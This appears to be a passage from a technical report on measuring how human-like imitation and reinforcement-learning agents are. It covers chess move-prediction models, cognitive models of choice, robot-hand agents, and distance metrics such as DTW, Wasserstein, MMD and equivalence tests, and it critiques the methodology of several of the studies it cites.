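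The newest models match human moves a few percentage points more often. In *Chessformer*, Monroe, Eilender and colleagues (2026) tested several generations of models on the same 884,049 positions from short games. The original Maia matched 51.6% of the human moves, Maia-2 52.0%, a text-based model called Allie 55.9%, and their own Maia-3 57.1%. Some of the progress came from showing the model earlier positions as well as the current one, which raised a small version of Maia-3 from 54.0% to 55.4% when it saw the previous seven.

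Dziwniel and Lu (2026), in *Temporal Conditioning for Human Behavioral Cloning in Chess*, added the players' clocks to the same design. Under Maia-3's test rules, their model matched 57.9% of human moves, while Maia-3 matched 57.5%. When the test also included the very fast games and time scrambles that those rules exclude, the figures were 56.8% and 55.5%, but Maia-3 had not been trained on such positions.

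A change of test set can easily hide differences this small. *Otter* (2026), which presents another model that uses the clock and the game's history, reports 55.2%, about two points above Maia-2. But it takes Maia-2's 53.25% from the Maia-2 paper, without rerunning the model. Maia-2 scored 52.0% on the positions that Monroe and colleagues used, so changing the positions can evidently move a score by over a point, more than half of the claimed improvement.

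### What a similar match rate can hide

Dziwniel and Lu also trained two nearly identical models, one that could see the clock and one that couldn't. Their match rates over all positions were 56.2% and 55.5%, a difference that seems negligible for most purposes. To check move quality, Dziwniel and Lu sampled moves from each model's probabilities and graded them with Stockfish.

When people had less than 5% of their time left, they blundered on 11.6% of moves. The model with the clock as an input blundered on 11.4%, and the model without it on 9.5%. The model without the clock had learned an average of calm and hurried play, so it played slightly too badly when there was plenty of time and too well when there was little. When the model with the clock was given the same positions but a false reading that showed plenty of time, its blunder rate fell to 9.0%. The usual chess tests would miss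 most of this effect because they drop moves made with under 30 seconds left.

Match rate is also a crude measure of individual style. *Matilda* (2026) describes earlier work in which tuning Maia to one player's games raised that player's match rate by 4 to 5 points. This took at least 5,000 games per player, and with about 1,000 the general model was often better. *Toward Modeling Player-Specific Chess Behaviors* (2026) tuned Maia-2 to individual players and gained only 0.5% on average, which it presents as further evidence that move accuracy is a poor way to judge style. That seems fair, though the small gain could also mean that the tuning didn't capture much style. In a game where most moves are forced or obvious, a player's habits show in only a small share of the decisions, so they have little effect on the average.

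### Estimating how predictable people are

Whether a 57% match rate is good depends on how predictable the human choices are. At the fork, we can compute the entropy of those choices and compare. In chess we usually can't, because two players seldom reach the same position outside the openings, and the tests discard the openings. Monroe and colleagues suspect that match rates for weak and middling players level off near 50% because those players are inconsistent. Strong players are more consistent but harder to model, and for them Maia-3 improved on earlier models without search by up to five points.

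The entropy of human choices limits how low any model's log loss can go. Song, Niv and Cai (2021), in *Using Recurrent Neural Networks to Understand Human Reward Learning*, explain that nobody can estimate this entropy directly in a task where each decision depends on earlier ones, because the exact same experience never occurs twice. They propose fitting a very flexible neural network to the human choices and using its score on unseen data as an estimate of the best achievable score.

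Except by luck in the sample, a network's log loss on new data can't fall below the true floor. An agent with a higher loss than the network has therefore missed a regularity in people's behaviour. If their losses are equal, there may still be regularities that both have missed.

In *Hybrid neural–cognitive models reveal how memory shapes human reward learning*, Eckstein, Summerfield and colleagues compared models with human choices one decision at a time, using over 600,000 choices from 862 people. On each trial, a person picked one of four options and won between 1 and 100 points, while the value of each option slowly drifted. The researchers tested many versions of the standard psychological model, in which people keep a running estimate of each option's value and nudge it after each reward. They trained each model on data from 80% of the people, used another 10% to choose settings, and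 tested it on the remaining 10%.

The best standard model scored 60.6% and the flexible network 68.3%, where chance is 25%. These scores are $\exp(-L)$, where $L$ is the log loss, so they are the geometric average of the probability given to the person's choice. Eckstein and colleagues describe them as percentages of choices predicted correctly, which is a different measure. A perfect copy of the people at our fork would score 35.7% on $\exp(-L)$.

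Converted back to nats, the scores are roughly 0.50 for the standard model, 0.38 for the network and 1.39 for chance. The standard model covers about 88% of the distance from chance to the network's score, which is the estimated ceiling. For an agent, this percentage is more informative than the raw log loss, provided the ceiling comes from the same people and task.

The estimate also depends on how much data the network was trained on and which inputs it received. Eckstein and colleagues found that the network's lead grew with the amount of training data, so a network fitted to a short log will make people look less predictable than they are. In chess, adding the clock as an input made players' choices more predictable.

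### Good predictions from the person's own history

Suppose the game saves the parcel players' keys 20 times a second, and in 95% of those records a player is holding the same keys as in the previous record. A rule that repeats the last keys then has a match rate of 95%. If we let this rule play, it holds down its first key until the session ends, so it never turns a corner. It seemed to turn corners in the open-loop test only because the person turned them first, which gave the rule a new key to copy.

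An agent trained on human episodes can learn this shortcut if its inputs include the previous action. The easiest safeguard is to report the repeat rule's score beside the agent's. Another is to score decisions where the person changed action separately from those where they didn't. Song and colleagues did this and found that their network's advantage over the best psychological model came mainly from decisions where the person changed action.

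Even an agent without this shortcut faces **compounding error**. When the agent acts alone, a mistake can lead it into an unfamiliar situation, where it is more likely to make another. In an open-loop test, a mistake affects only one decision, because the next situation is again one that a person reached.

Say that in situations people reach, an agent does something no person would do once in every 1,000 decisions. Over an episode of 100 decisions that comes to 0.1 strange actions on average, if each does no further harm. At the other extreme, suppose the first strange action puts the agent in a place where everything it does is strange. The expected number is then

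$$\sum_{t=1}^{100} \left(1 - 0.999^t\right) \approx 4.9$$

or about fifty times as many. For an episode of 200 decisions it is 18.8. Doubling the length nearly quadruples the damage, since a longer episode gives the agent more chances to go wrong and more time to stay wrong. Real tasks fall somewhere between the extremes. Someone who steps off the pavement can step back on, but a player who drops the parcel in the harbour has no such option. The open-loop score is the same in either case, so it can't show which kind of task the agent is in.

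### Requiring the model to behave as well as predict

Cognitive scientists ran into this problem with models of people. In *The importance of falsification in computational cognitive modeling* (2017), Palminteri, Wyart and Koechlin argued that predicting choices better than a rival model isn't enough. Researchers should also run the model on its own and, however well it predicts, reject it if it can't produce the pattern of behaviour they want to explain.

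Eckstein and colleagues cite that argument and report both tests. After scoring predictions, they had each fitted model play the same reward schedules as the people, making its own choices and receiving their outcomes. They call this "open-loop" simulation because the model doesn't receive the human choices. This report uses the term in the opposite sense. Three of their models were hybrids that kept the structure of the psychological model and replaced its equations with small networks. The first could learn any rule for updating an option's value, the second could also take the other options into account, and the third had a memory of the whole session.

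| | Prediction score | Average run of one repeated choice | Times a player tried all four options in a row |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | | 6.9 | 5.4 |
| Flexible update rule | 60.8% | 4.5 | 2.7 |
| Plus other options | 65.4% | 5.5 | 3.9 |
| Plus memory | 68.3% | 7.5 | 4.6 |

Here the two tests rank the models in the same order, though they could have differed. The simulations also show what the models got wrong. When an option had given a higher reward on the latest try than on the one before, people were more likely to stay with it. The standard model and the first hybrid did the opposite, because a high reward further back still raised their running average. A score of 60.6% doesn't show this error. Even the hybrid with memory, which predicted as well as the unrestricted network, went through all four options less often than people did.

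A model can also match the average person but miss the differences between people. Song and colleagues' first network predicted choices better than the best psychological model, but in simulation it reproduced only average behavior. It missed, for example, the variation in how many features people chose and how often they switched. Giving the network a short code for each participant barely improved its predictions but restored the variation in simulation. Giving it each person's real choices for the first two trials also restored some of the variation. In the prediction test, the network had been able to infer these differences from each person's earlier choices.

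The same dispute has arisen over Centaur, a language model that Binz and colleagues presented in *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition* (*Nature*, 2025). They built it by fine-tuning an existing language model on more than ten million choices from 160 psychology experiments, written out as text. Given what a new participant had done so far, Centaur predicted the next choice better than specialised psychological models in almost every experiment.

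Namazova and colleagues (2025), in *Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind*, accept that Centaur predicts well, but report that its behaviour departs systematically from people's when it generates the choices itself. They conclude that it can't yet stand in for human participants. The original Centaur paper does include free simulations of a few tasks, in which Centaur behaved much as people did. But a few tasks out of 160 are weak evidence that it can stand in for people generally. Accurate next-choice predictions on the rest don't provide the missing evidence, because in those tests Centaur predicted each choice from a history that a real participant had produced.

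## Measuring the distance between whole episodes

To find out how an agent behaves without a person's history to follow, an evaluator has to let it act for whole episodes and compare those with the log. This closed-loop comparison has three steps:

1. Run the agent in the simulator many times, with the same starting situations and stopping rule that the people had.
2. Describe every episode, human or agent, by the same features, such as its duration or the player's position at each moment.
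3. Compute a distance between the two sets of descriptions.

Comparing whole episodes doesn't require matching the agent's decisions to the human's one by one, which is impossible once the agent takes a different street. But the evaluator has to choose which features to compare, and the result can depend on that choice.

### Which differences count

If duration is the only feature, an agent that walks the whole parcel round backwards at normal speed is indistinguishable from a human. Adding more features would reveal the difference, but the evaluator then has to decide how much weight to give each one.

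Suppose a person takes 240 seconds and walks 400 metres. Agent C takes 250 seconds over the same distance, and Agent D takes 240 seconds but walks 430 metres. If we add up the differences, C is 10 away from the person and D is 30 away, so C is closer. If the log records distances in kilometres, C is still 10 away but D is 0.03 away, so D is closer.

The usual fix is to divide each feature by its standard deviation among people. If the standard deviation is 5 seconds for time and 60 metres for distance, C is 2 standard deviations away and D is 0.5. This removes the units but gives a very large weight to features on which people hardly vary. Near-duplicate features also add weight. A simulated hand that can move in 24 independent ways contributes 24 numbers, which can easily outweigh the one number for how far a nail has gone in.

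### Dynamic time warping

Two episodes rarely have the same length, so an evaluator can't compare them second by second. Dynamic time warping (DTW) matches each moment of one episode with at least one moment of the other, in chronological order, and uses the matching with the smallest total distance.

Suppose a person's position along a street, in metres, is 0, 2, 2, 4 in successive seconds, with a short pause at 2. The agent's is 0, 2, 5. If $x_i$ is the person's $i$-th position and $y_j$ is the agent's $j$-th, the smallest total up to that pair is

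$$D(i,j) = |x_i - y_j| + \min\{D(i-1,j),\ D(i,j-1),\ D(i-1,j-1)\}$$

The calculation starts from $D(1,1) = |x_1 - y_1|$ and fills in a table from the top left, skipping any neighbour that doesn't exist:

| | Agent at 0 | Agent at 2 | Agent at 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person at 0 | 0 | 2 | 7 |
| Person at 2 | 2 | 0 | 3 |
| Person at 2 | 4 | 0 | 3 |
| Person at 4 | 8 | 2 | **1** |

The bottom right cell gives the DTW distance, 1 metre, which comes entirely from the final positions. The pause adds nothing because both of the person's moments at 2 match the agent's single moment there, and a pause of a full minute wouldn't add anything either. DTW on positions is therefore a poor measure of hesitation, though DTW on key presses would register it.

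The result is a sum, so it also tends to grow with episode length. Dividing by the number of matched pairs removes most of that effect.

### Wasserstein distance

Wasserstein distance compares two sets of values. It is the smallest average change that would turn one set into the other. Suppose four people finish a task in 10, 12, 14 and 20 seconds, and the agent always finishes in 14. With a single feature, the cheapest way to match the sets is to sort both and pair them in order:

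| People | Agent | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 14 | 4 |
| 12 | 14 | 2 |
| 14 | 14 | 0 |
| 20 | 14 | 6 |

The gaps add up to 12, so the distance is 12/4 = 3 seconds. Both means are 14 seconds, so comparing them would show no difference. With several features there is no single order to sort by, so a computer has to search for the matching with the smallest total distance.

Unlike total variation distance, Wasserstein distance depends on how far apart the options are. At the fork, where people split 50/30/20, an agent that splits 70/10/20 and one that splits 60/40/0 both have a total variation distance of 0.20. Suppose routes 1 and 2 are one block apart and the docks on route 3 are five blocks from either. Matching the human split requires shifting 20% of the first agent's episodes by one block, for a Wasserstein distance of 0.2 blocks. For the second agent, it requires shifting 20% by five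 blocks, for a distance of 1.0.

Wasserstein distance on a set of positions ignores their order, so an agent that visits all the right places in reverse has a distance of zero from the human episodes. DTW would usually distinguish them, so it is worth reporting both measures.

DTW gives a distance between two episodes, so the evaluator still has to combine many distances into one score. A common method averages over every pair of one human and one agent episode, but this favours typical behaviour, as match rate does. With the finishing times above, the agent that always takes 14 seconds is 3 seconds from a person on average. An agent that reproduced all four human times exactly would be 4 seconds away on average, because its 10-second episodes are also compared with the person who took 20.

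### Seven agents with a robot hand

*Learning Human-Like RL Agents Through Trajectory Optimization With Action Quantization* applies both measures to four tasks for a simulated robot hand: opening a door, hammering a nail, turning a pen to match a target, and moving a ball. Each task has 25 successful human demonstrations. The researchers trained on 22 and tested on the other three.

The comparison covered seven agents. BC (behavioural cloning) learns to copy the human action in each state. SAC learns from reward alone, while IQL and RLPD use both reward and the demonstrations. The other three are SAC, IQL and RLPD each combined with MAQ, which cuts the demonstrations into sequences of eight or nine actions and condenses them into a small set of typical sequences. The agent then picks from this set rather than controlling the hand step by step.

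The researchers computed DTW and Wasserstein distance separately for states and actions, then put all four measures on the anchored scale, where 1 is the human baseline and 0 is a random agent. They also recruited 19 human judges. In a Turing test, the judges had to pick the human clip from a pair, so they would pick the clip of an agent indistinguishable from a person half the time. In the ranking test, both clips could come from agents. The table gives averages over the four tasks.

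| | DTW, states | DTW, actions | Wasserstein, states | Wasserstein, actions | Task success | Turing test wins | Ranking wins |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BC | 0.16 | 0.49 | 0.32 | 0.45 | 11% | 24% | 43% |
| SAC | −0.49 | −0.26 | −0.17 | −0.04 | 19% | 19% | 14% |
| IQL | 0.21 | 0.52 | 0.38 | 0.48 | 14% | 13% | 38% |
| RLPD | 0.10 | 0.34 | 0.08 | 0.24 | 68% | 24% | 38% |
| MAQ+SAC | 0.56 | 0.76 | 0.59 | 0.71 | 28% | 34% | 61% |
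| MAQ+IQL | 0.63 | 0.82 | 0.64 | 0.74 | 39% | 32% | 61% |
| MAQ+RLPD | 0.56 | 0.78 | 0.61 | 0.70 | 52% | 39% | 71% |
| People | | | | | | | 74% |

The similarity scores match the judges' choices on the main result, that the three MAQ agents are more human-like than the other four. If every judge finished the survey, each agent appeared in 76 Turing trials. The MAQ agents won about 35% of their trials and the others won about 20%, a gap of almost four standard errors if we treat the trials as independent.

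The judges' comments help explain the gap. RLPD opened the door in 96% of episodes, but it pressed the handle with the back of its hand while pulling. One judge wrote that it was "glitching its hand through the door handle". RLPD's state DTW score on that task was −0.06, slightly worse than the random agent's.

Among the three MAQ agents, MAQ+IQL leads on all four similarity scores but comes last in the Turing test, with 32% against 39% for MAQ+RLPD. The standard error of that difference is about 8 points, so it could easily be chance. The judges' other answers are also inconclusive. MAQ+RLPD won the ranking test by 10 points, yet more judges put MAQ+IQL in first place than any other agent. Among the agents without MAQ, IQL has the best similarity scores and the worst Turing result, but it ties with RLPD in the ranking test.

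On the pen task, neither the similarity scores nor the human judgments separate the agents well. BC's four similarity scores are within 0.02 of MAQ+IQL's, and the judges found human and agent clips hardest to tell apart on this task. Only two judges ranked the human demonstration first, while six chose MAQ+IQL and five chose RLPD. No agent succeeded more than 62% of the time, so the MAQ paper's suggestion that the pen is relatively easy for agents to master seems doubtful.

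### A nail that stays out

On the hammer task, MAQ+IQL scored 0.92 for action DTW and 0.84 for action Wasserstein distance, although its success rate was zero. The actions cover only the hand's joints, so an agent can make very human movements without driving the nail in. The state features include the object, but the state scores didn't clearly reflect the failure either. HiMAQ+IQL, the version from *Enhancing Human-Likeness in Reinforcement Learning Agents via Hierarchical Macro Action Quantization*, succeeded in 87% of hammer episodes, yet all four of its similarity scores were within 0.04 of MAQ+IQL's.

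An evaluator who wants success to count should report it separately, or describe the nail with a feature that has enough weight. The same applies to any brief but important event, because averaging over hundreds of time steps gives it very little influence.

The step limit also matters here. The simulator cut agents off after 200 steps, while people took 451 steps on average to drive in the nail. When the MAQ researchers raised the limit to 450, MAQ+RLPD's success rate rose from 56% to 72%. They say the agent kept its human-likeness scores, but all four raw distances grew by 12% to 25%. Longer episodes may explain part of the increase in DTW, but length alone doesn't raise Wasserstein distance, because it is an average.

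### A second panel and its choice of clips

HiMAQ adds a second, finer level to MAQ's set of action sequences. Its average similarity scores are up to 0.07 higher than those of the matching MAQ agents. The HiMAQ paper reuses the published scores for the seven earlier agents because its own reruns were slightly worse, so the comparison if anything favors the earlier agents.

HiMAQ's 22 judges took the same two kinds of test. HiMAQ+RLPD won 43% of its Turing trials, HiMAQ+IQL 38% and HiMAQ+SAC 34%. The judges also reassessed the earlier agents, and MAQ+RLPD won 37%. With roughly 50 trials per agent, HiMAQ+RLPD's 6-point lead over MAQ+RLPD could easily be due to chance. The ranking test gives stronger evidence of improvement for two of the methods. HiMAQ+IQL won 51% of its pairings against 36% for MAQ+IQL, and HiMAQ+SAC won 52% against 38% for MAQ+SAC. The paper lists the small panel and the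 lack of significance tests as limitations.

MAQ+RLPD won 71% of its ranking pairings in the first study and 48% in the second. The second ranking left out the four weakest agents, so MAQ+RLPD faced stronger opponents, and its lower win rate doesn't mean it had become less convincing. Turing win rates are easier to compare between studies because the opponent is always a person. The seven agents that appear in both studies have Turing win rates within two points of each other, closer than one would expect from samples this small.

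The scores again don't match the judges' assessments. HiMAQ+IQL has the highest similarity scores, or ties for them, but HiMAQ+RLPD does best with the judges in both tests. Judges commented that IQL agents touched objects with a precision and force that felt mechanical, while RLPD agents approached more gradually. Contact takes up only a small part of an episode, so it could be another brief event that the averages mostly miss.

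The judges may also have had a different standard in mind. People recorded the demonstrations by controlling the hand remotely. In one clip, the operator overshot the target twice and corrected, and a judge marked the clip as non-human. An agent that imitated such corrections would match the recorded data more closely but look less human to that judge.

A more serious problem is that HiMAQ took its clips from only the top five of 25 episodes for each agent and task, ranked by a score that combined success and human-likeness. HiMAQ presents this selection as part of the MAQ protocol, but the MAQ appendix gives no rule for selecting clips, so it is unclear whether the MAQ study did the same.

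This kind of selection can change how the agents rank. Suppose judges mistake Agent E for a person in 30% of trials, whichever episode they see. Agent F fools them half the time in five of its 25 episodes and never in the rest. F therefore fools judges in 10% of trials on average, so E is more convincing. If the score uses only F's five good episodes, F's rate rises to 50% while E's stays at 30%. Applying the same rule to every agent, as the HiMAQ researchers did, doesn't prevent this, because erratic agents gain more from it than consistent ones.

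It also makes the judges a weaker check on the similarity scores. The paper doesn't define the human-likeness part of the ranking score, but that part presumably uses the same kind of measure the judges are supposed to validate. If so, the judges never saw the episodes that scored as least human, and some of the agreement between the judges and the measure comes from the selection. Drawing clips at random from all 25 episodes would have avoided this without extra work.

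### Three held-out demonstrations

All of the similarity scores depend on three test demonstrations per task, which is enough to show large differences. On state DTW, MAQ+SAC averaged 0.56 and SAC averaged −0.49, and MAQ+SAC was ahead on all four tasks. A different choice of three demonstrations seems unlikely to reverse that result.

Three demonstrations are too few to show how varied people are, though. If a fifth of human demonstrations involve an unusual grip, there is about an even chance that none of the three test demonstrations does. In that case, an agent that uses the grip as often as people do would score worse than one that never uses it.

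The human baseline also has a problem. The MAQ paper's appendix lists raw distances for the test demonstrations, which serve as the baseline, and for the training demonstrations. On the door task, the state DTW distance is 193 for the test demonstrations and 285 for the training demonstrations, compared with 644 for the random agent. Over all tasks and measures, the test distance averages 68% of the training distance. The appendix doesn't explain the gap, but a gap of about this size would result if the researchers compared each of the three test demonstrations with all three, including itself. Three of the nine distances would then be zero, which would reduce the average by a third.

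If the training figures are distances between the training and test demonstrations, as they appear to be, we can put those human demonstrations on the same scale as the agents:

| | DTW, states | DTW, actions | Wasserstein, states | Wasserstein, actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human training demonstrations | 0.62 | 0.75 | 0.70 | 0.79 |
| MAQ+IQL | 0.63 | 0.82 | 0.64 | 0.74 |

A score of 1 is too strict a target, since other human demonstrations don't reach it either. MAQ+IQL is about as close to the test demonstrations as those other human demonstrations are. Its lead on DTW may only mean that it sticks to typical movements, which score well when distances are averaged over pairs.

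Even a correctly computed baseline would be based on only the three pairwise distances among three demonstrations. The reported spread of the state DTW baseline is 16% to 25% of its value, depending on the task, so leads of a few hundredths, such as most of HiMAQ's over MAQ, are too small to interpret.

One improvement is to hold out five of the 25 demonstrations at a time and train five times, so that each demonstration serves once as test data. A training run takes about one hour on a graphics processor for MAQ+RLPD and nine for MAQ+IQL, so this is practical for one task at a time. Neither paper reports how many people recorded the demonstrations, though, so even this might not show how far the results apply to other people.

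## Testing whether agent and human behaviour can be told apart

Two sets of episodes almost always differ a little, even when the same people produced both. Before interpreting a distance, an evaluator can therefore check for reliable evidence that the human episodes and the agent's rollouts differ at all. Two methods can do this, and the only labels they need are whether a person or the agent produced each episode. A two-sample test measures the distance between the two sets and checks whether chance could explain it. A trained classifier predicts from a single episode whether a person or the agent produced it.

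### Maximum mean discrepancy

A common distance for two-sample tests is maximum mean discrepancy (MMD), which compares how similar episodes are within each group and across the groups. It requires a kernel $k(x, y)$, a function that gives the similarity of two episodes. If $x$ and $x'$ are random human episodes and $y$ and $y'$ are random agent episodes, then

$$\text{MMD}^2 = \mathbb{E}[k(x, x')] + \mathbb{E}[k(y, y')] - 2\,\mathbb{E}[k(x, y)].$$

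At the fork, a simple kernel equals 1 if two episodes take the same route and 0 if they don't. The similarity between people and an agent is then the probability that they take the same route, which is 0.50 for Agent A and 0.37 for Agent B. Within each group, the probability that two random episodes take the same route is 0.38 for people, 1 for Agent A and 0.365 for Agent B.

- Agent A: $0.38 + 1 - 2 \times 0.50 = 0.38$
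- Agent B: $0.38 + 0.365 - 2 \times 0.37 = 0.005$

A has the better match rate, but its episodes are far more alike than people's are. MMD penalises this, so B is much closer to the human data by that measure.

For continuous features such as positions, the usual choice is the Gaussian kernel, $k(x, y) = \exp(-\|x - y\|^2 / 2\sigma^2)$. The bandwidth $\sigma$ sets how quickly similarity falls with distance. Two episodes have a similarity of 0.61 when they are one bandwidth apart and 0.01 when they are three bandwidths apart. With this kernel, the true MMD is zero only if the two distributions are identical, so it also reflects differences in spread or shape between distributions with the same average.

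The choice of bandwidth can change which of two agents looks more human. Suppose people always stop at the kerb. Agent G always stops 1 metre short, while Agent H stops at the kerb in 80% of episodes and 10 metres short in the rest. With a bandwidth of half a metre, the squared MMD is 1.73 for G and 0.08 for H, so H looks more human. With a bandwidth of 10 metres, it is 0.010 for G and 0.031 for H, so G looks more human.

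*A Test of Relative Similarity For Model Selection in Generative Models* (2015) compares two candidates by measuring both against the same reference sample, and allows for the correlation this creates. Zhou, Peng and colleagues (2025), in *Anchor-based Maximum Discrepancy for Relative Similarity Testing*, point out that someone who has already decided which candidate should win can look for a kernel that supports the claim. Their method learns the kernel and the direction of the comparison together before testing the result. A simpler safeguard is to fix the kernel bandwidth before looking at any agent, for example at the median distance between episodes from the people kept for tuning.

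### Checking the distance against chance

To find out whether an observed distance is larger than chance would produce, an evaluator can use a permutation test:

1. Compute the MMD between the human and agent episodes.
2. Put all the episodes together, shuffle the authorship labels, and compute the MMD again.
3. Repeat the shuffle about 1,000 times.
4. Find the share of shuffles with a distance at least as large as the real one. This is the p-value.

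If agents and humans behave the same way, the real labels will typically separate the episodes no better than shuffled ones, and a very small p-value is unlikely. However, the shuffle treats every episode as independent, so the p-value will be too small when many episodes come from a few players.

The standard test is of little use for ranking agents. Colbert and Saeedi note that an earlier MMD permutation test gave p-values of almost always 0. They therefore designed a deliberately less sensitive test and used its p-value as a similarity score:

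1. Cut each episode into short movements of $T$ steps and subtract the starting position from each.
2. Draw $m$ human movements and $m$ agent movements and compute the MMD between them. Do this 1,000 times.
3. Mix the human and agent movements, draw two samples of $m$ from the mixture, and compute the MMD between those. Do this 1,000 times as well.
4. Find the value that separates the lowest share $\alpha$ of the distances in step 2 from the rest. The score is the percentage of distances in step 3 that exceed it.

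If people and the agent behave identically, steps 2 and 3 produce the same range of distances, so the highest score is about $1 - \alpha$, or 90% with $\alpha = 0.10$. If the agent behaves differently, the distances in step 2 are larger and fewer of the mixed distances exceed the value.

The score does not fall in proportion to the difference between agent and human behaviour. In a simulation with 128 features, Colbert and Saeedi shifted one of two identical sources in steps of 0.02 standard deviations. The first step lowered the score by under 3 points and the third by 26, so an agent that scores twice as high as another is not necessarily twice as human-like.

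### What the scores show about people

Colbert and Saeedi applied the test to two sets of recordings. The first came from Devlin and colleagues, who had published episodes of people and two trained agents navigating a 3D game level. The "symbolic" agent receives a few numbers, such as the direction and distance of the goal, and the "hybrid" agent also receives a coarse depth image. In the second set, two people and two agents collected tokens in 40 randomly generated mazes. One of these agents was trained on reward, and the other followed a script that used a map of the walkable ground. The table gives results for $T = 4$ and $\alpha = 0.10$.

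| Recordings | Comparison | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Game level | Random half of the human episodes against the other half | 90.5% |
| | Hybrid agent against all human episodes | 19.6% |
| | Symbolic agent against all human episodes | 8.6% |
| Maze | One person against the other | 70.1% |
| | Trained agent against both people pooled | 74.2% |
| | Scripted agent against both people pooled | 0.0% |

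The 90.5% is a weak human baseline. The data didn't record who played each episode, so the researchers could only split the episodes at random, which probably put some of every player's episodes in both halves. The result shows that the test reaches its ceiling when the sources are the same, but it doesn't measure how much people differ. In the maze, where the researchers could separate the two players, the human score was 20 points below that ceiling.

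The trained maze agent appears closer to people than they are to each other. This can happen because the agent is compared with the players' pooled choices, while the players are compared with one another. Suppose one player turns left at 80% of junctions and the other at 20%. The total variation distance between them is 0.60. Their pooled rate is 50%, so an agent that turns left 60% of the time is 0.10 from the pool. The first player is 0.30 from the pool, which includes their own episodes.

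Comparing the agent with each player separately would be fairer, and would raise its average distance in this example from 0.10 to 0.30. The agent would still be closer to each player than the players are to each other, because it lies between them. Finding out whether anyone else plays like the agent would require recordings from more people.

The lead in the maze also depends on the settings. With movements of 16 steps instead of four, the two people score 79.4% against each other and the agent scores 74.7%. At 32 steps, the scores are 77.3% and 78.3%. Repeated runs of the same comparison typically differed by two or three points, but they all resampled the same recordings, so they don't show how much the result would change with other players.

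Short movements also limit what the score can detect. The agent's longest maze episode had about 12,900 steps, and a four-step movement with its starting position removed contains almost no information about the route. An agent that steered like a person but collected the tokens in an order nobody would choose could still score well. The scripted agent's score of zero is consistent with the score reflecting steering more than route, since that agent hit walls 0.16 times per maze segment, compared with 0.46 and 0.75 for the two people and 0.81 for the trained agent.

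### From "no difference found" to "close enough"

A p-value depends on the sample size as well as on the agent. Suppose the log and the rollouts happen to show the true shares for route 1, 50% for people and 45% for Agent B. If each person contributes one episode, an ordinary test of the difference gives:

| Episodes on each side | p-value | 90% interval for the difference, in percentage points |
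|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.48 | −16.6 to +6.6 |
| 1,000 | 0.025 | −8.7 to −1.3 |
| 10,000 | about $10^{-12}$ | −6.2 to −3.8 |

Agent B's behaviour is the same in every row. The number of movements $m$ has the same effect in Colbert and Saeedi's test. The test used 250 movements for the game level and 1,000 for the maze, so the hybrid agent's 19.6% and the maze agent's 74.2% cannot be compared directly.

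*Kernel Tests of Equivalence* (Liu and Gandy, 2026) gives two reasons not to use a standard test as evidence of similarity. The test may miss a real difference when there is little data, and with enough data it will reject almost any model, because no model is exactly right. In equivalence testing, the evaluator instead chooses the largest acceptable difference, assumes that the agent differs from humans by at least that much, and looks for evidence against this assumption. Liu and Gandy provide versions for MMD, so the method can compare whole distributions as well as single averages.

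For a single share, the agent passes if the whole 90% interval for the difference between its share and the human share lies within the margin. With a margin of 10 percentage points and 100 episodes on each side, Agent B fails, but the standard test doesn't find a difference either, so there is too little data to draw any conclusion. With 1,000 episodes on each side, B passes, although the standard test does detect a difference from people.

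The evaluator has to choose the margin before seeing the results, because a margin chosen afterwards tends to be just wide enough to cover the observed difference. *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions* (2026) deposited its margins before the first run. For the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to divide a sum and the other can refuse, the margin was 5% of the sum.

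The human-to-human distance is an obvious starting point for a margin on behaviour. In *Are Two Datasets Close Enough With Statistical Significance?*, Zhou, Peng and colleagues (2025) propose the general version, which uses the distance between a known pair of datasets as the tolerance for a new pair. They also explain that if two groups may differ by some amount, their episodes aren't interchangeable, so shuffling labels no longer shows what chance would produce. Their test starts by assuming that the pair is within tolerance, so a pass could again reflect a lack of data. The assumption in Liu and Gandy's test is safer for claiming that an agent is close to people.

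None of this establishes that a statistical distance reflects what people perceive. As one check, Colbert and Saeedi show that their score ranks the hybrid agent above the symbolic one, as human judges had done. But with only two agents, a random ranking would agree with the judges half the time. The hybrid agent came first at all 12 combinations of $T$ and $\alpha$ they tried, but these reused the same episodes of the same two agents, so they aren't 12 independent confirmations. Matching the judges' order of five agents would have been stronger evidence, because a random ranking would do so only 1 time in 120.

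### Training a classifier on authorship

With equal numbers of human and agent episodes, the best accuracy that any authorship classifier can reach is

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\left(1 + d_{TV}\right),$$

where $d_{TV}$ is the total variation distance between the two sources. A classifier that sees only the route taken at the fork can recognise Agent A's episodes with 75% accuracy at best and Agent B's with 52.5%. A real classifier may fall well short of the best one. High accuracy on new episodes is therefore good evidence of a difference, but accuracy near 50% could just mean that the classifier is weak.

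In the Navigation Turing Test, Devlin and colleagues checked such classifiers against human judges. Seven people made 140 recordings of the task, which was to reach one of 16 possible goals in a game level. The researchers trained and tuned the classifiers on 198 agent episodes and 100 recordings from four of the players. They tested them on the other three players and later versions of the agents. All six classifiers learned from proxy labels.

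Sixty judges each watched ten pairs of clips and chose the clip in each pair that seemed more likely to be human. In the first study, each of 30 judges compared a person with the hybrid agent six times and the two agents with each other four times. The second study replaced the hybrid agent with the symbolic one in the six comparisons with a person. Across both studies, the classifiers were tested on 12 pairs of a person and an agent and eight pairs of two agents. The table gives averages over five training runs.

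| What the classifier sees | Finds the human clip | Agrees with most judges on which agent is more human-like |
|---|---|---|
| Positions, one step at a time | 0.850 | 0.475 |
| Positions, in sequence | 0.850 | 0.400 |
| Video, one frame at a time | 0.633 | 0.225 |
| Video, in sequence | 0.767 | 0.425 |
| Route drawn on an overhead map | 0.583 | 0.525 |
| Video squeezed into one image | 0.717 | 0.475 |

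The best classifiers used only positions, which the judges never saw in that form, and identified the person in about 10 of the 12 pairs. Devlin and colleagues suspect that the video classifiers, which have far more detail to learn from, overfitted to the training clips.

No classifier did much better than chance on pairs of agents, which carry the same proxy label. With eight pairs, one answer changes a score by 12.5 percentage points, so the differences between the classifiers in that column mean little.

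The classifiers' agreement with judges on the other 12 pairs is less impressive than it sounds, because most judges picked the person every time, and a classifier that could tell which clip came from the person automatically agreed with them. The classifiers' confidence correlated weakly at best with the share of judges who chose a clip, with rank correlations between −0.04 and 0.36.

### How stable the judges are

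When the judges compared the two agents directly, they chose the hybrid agent 78% of the time in the first study and 62% in the second. Devlin and colleagues think the clips are unlikely to explain the difference, because they had matched them across the studies. They suggest that the judges' other trials influenced them. Those trials compared the hybrid agent with people in the first study and the symbolic agent with people in the second. If so, how human an agent seems depends partly on what else the judge has watched, and there is no single correct percentage for a classifier to predict.

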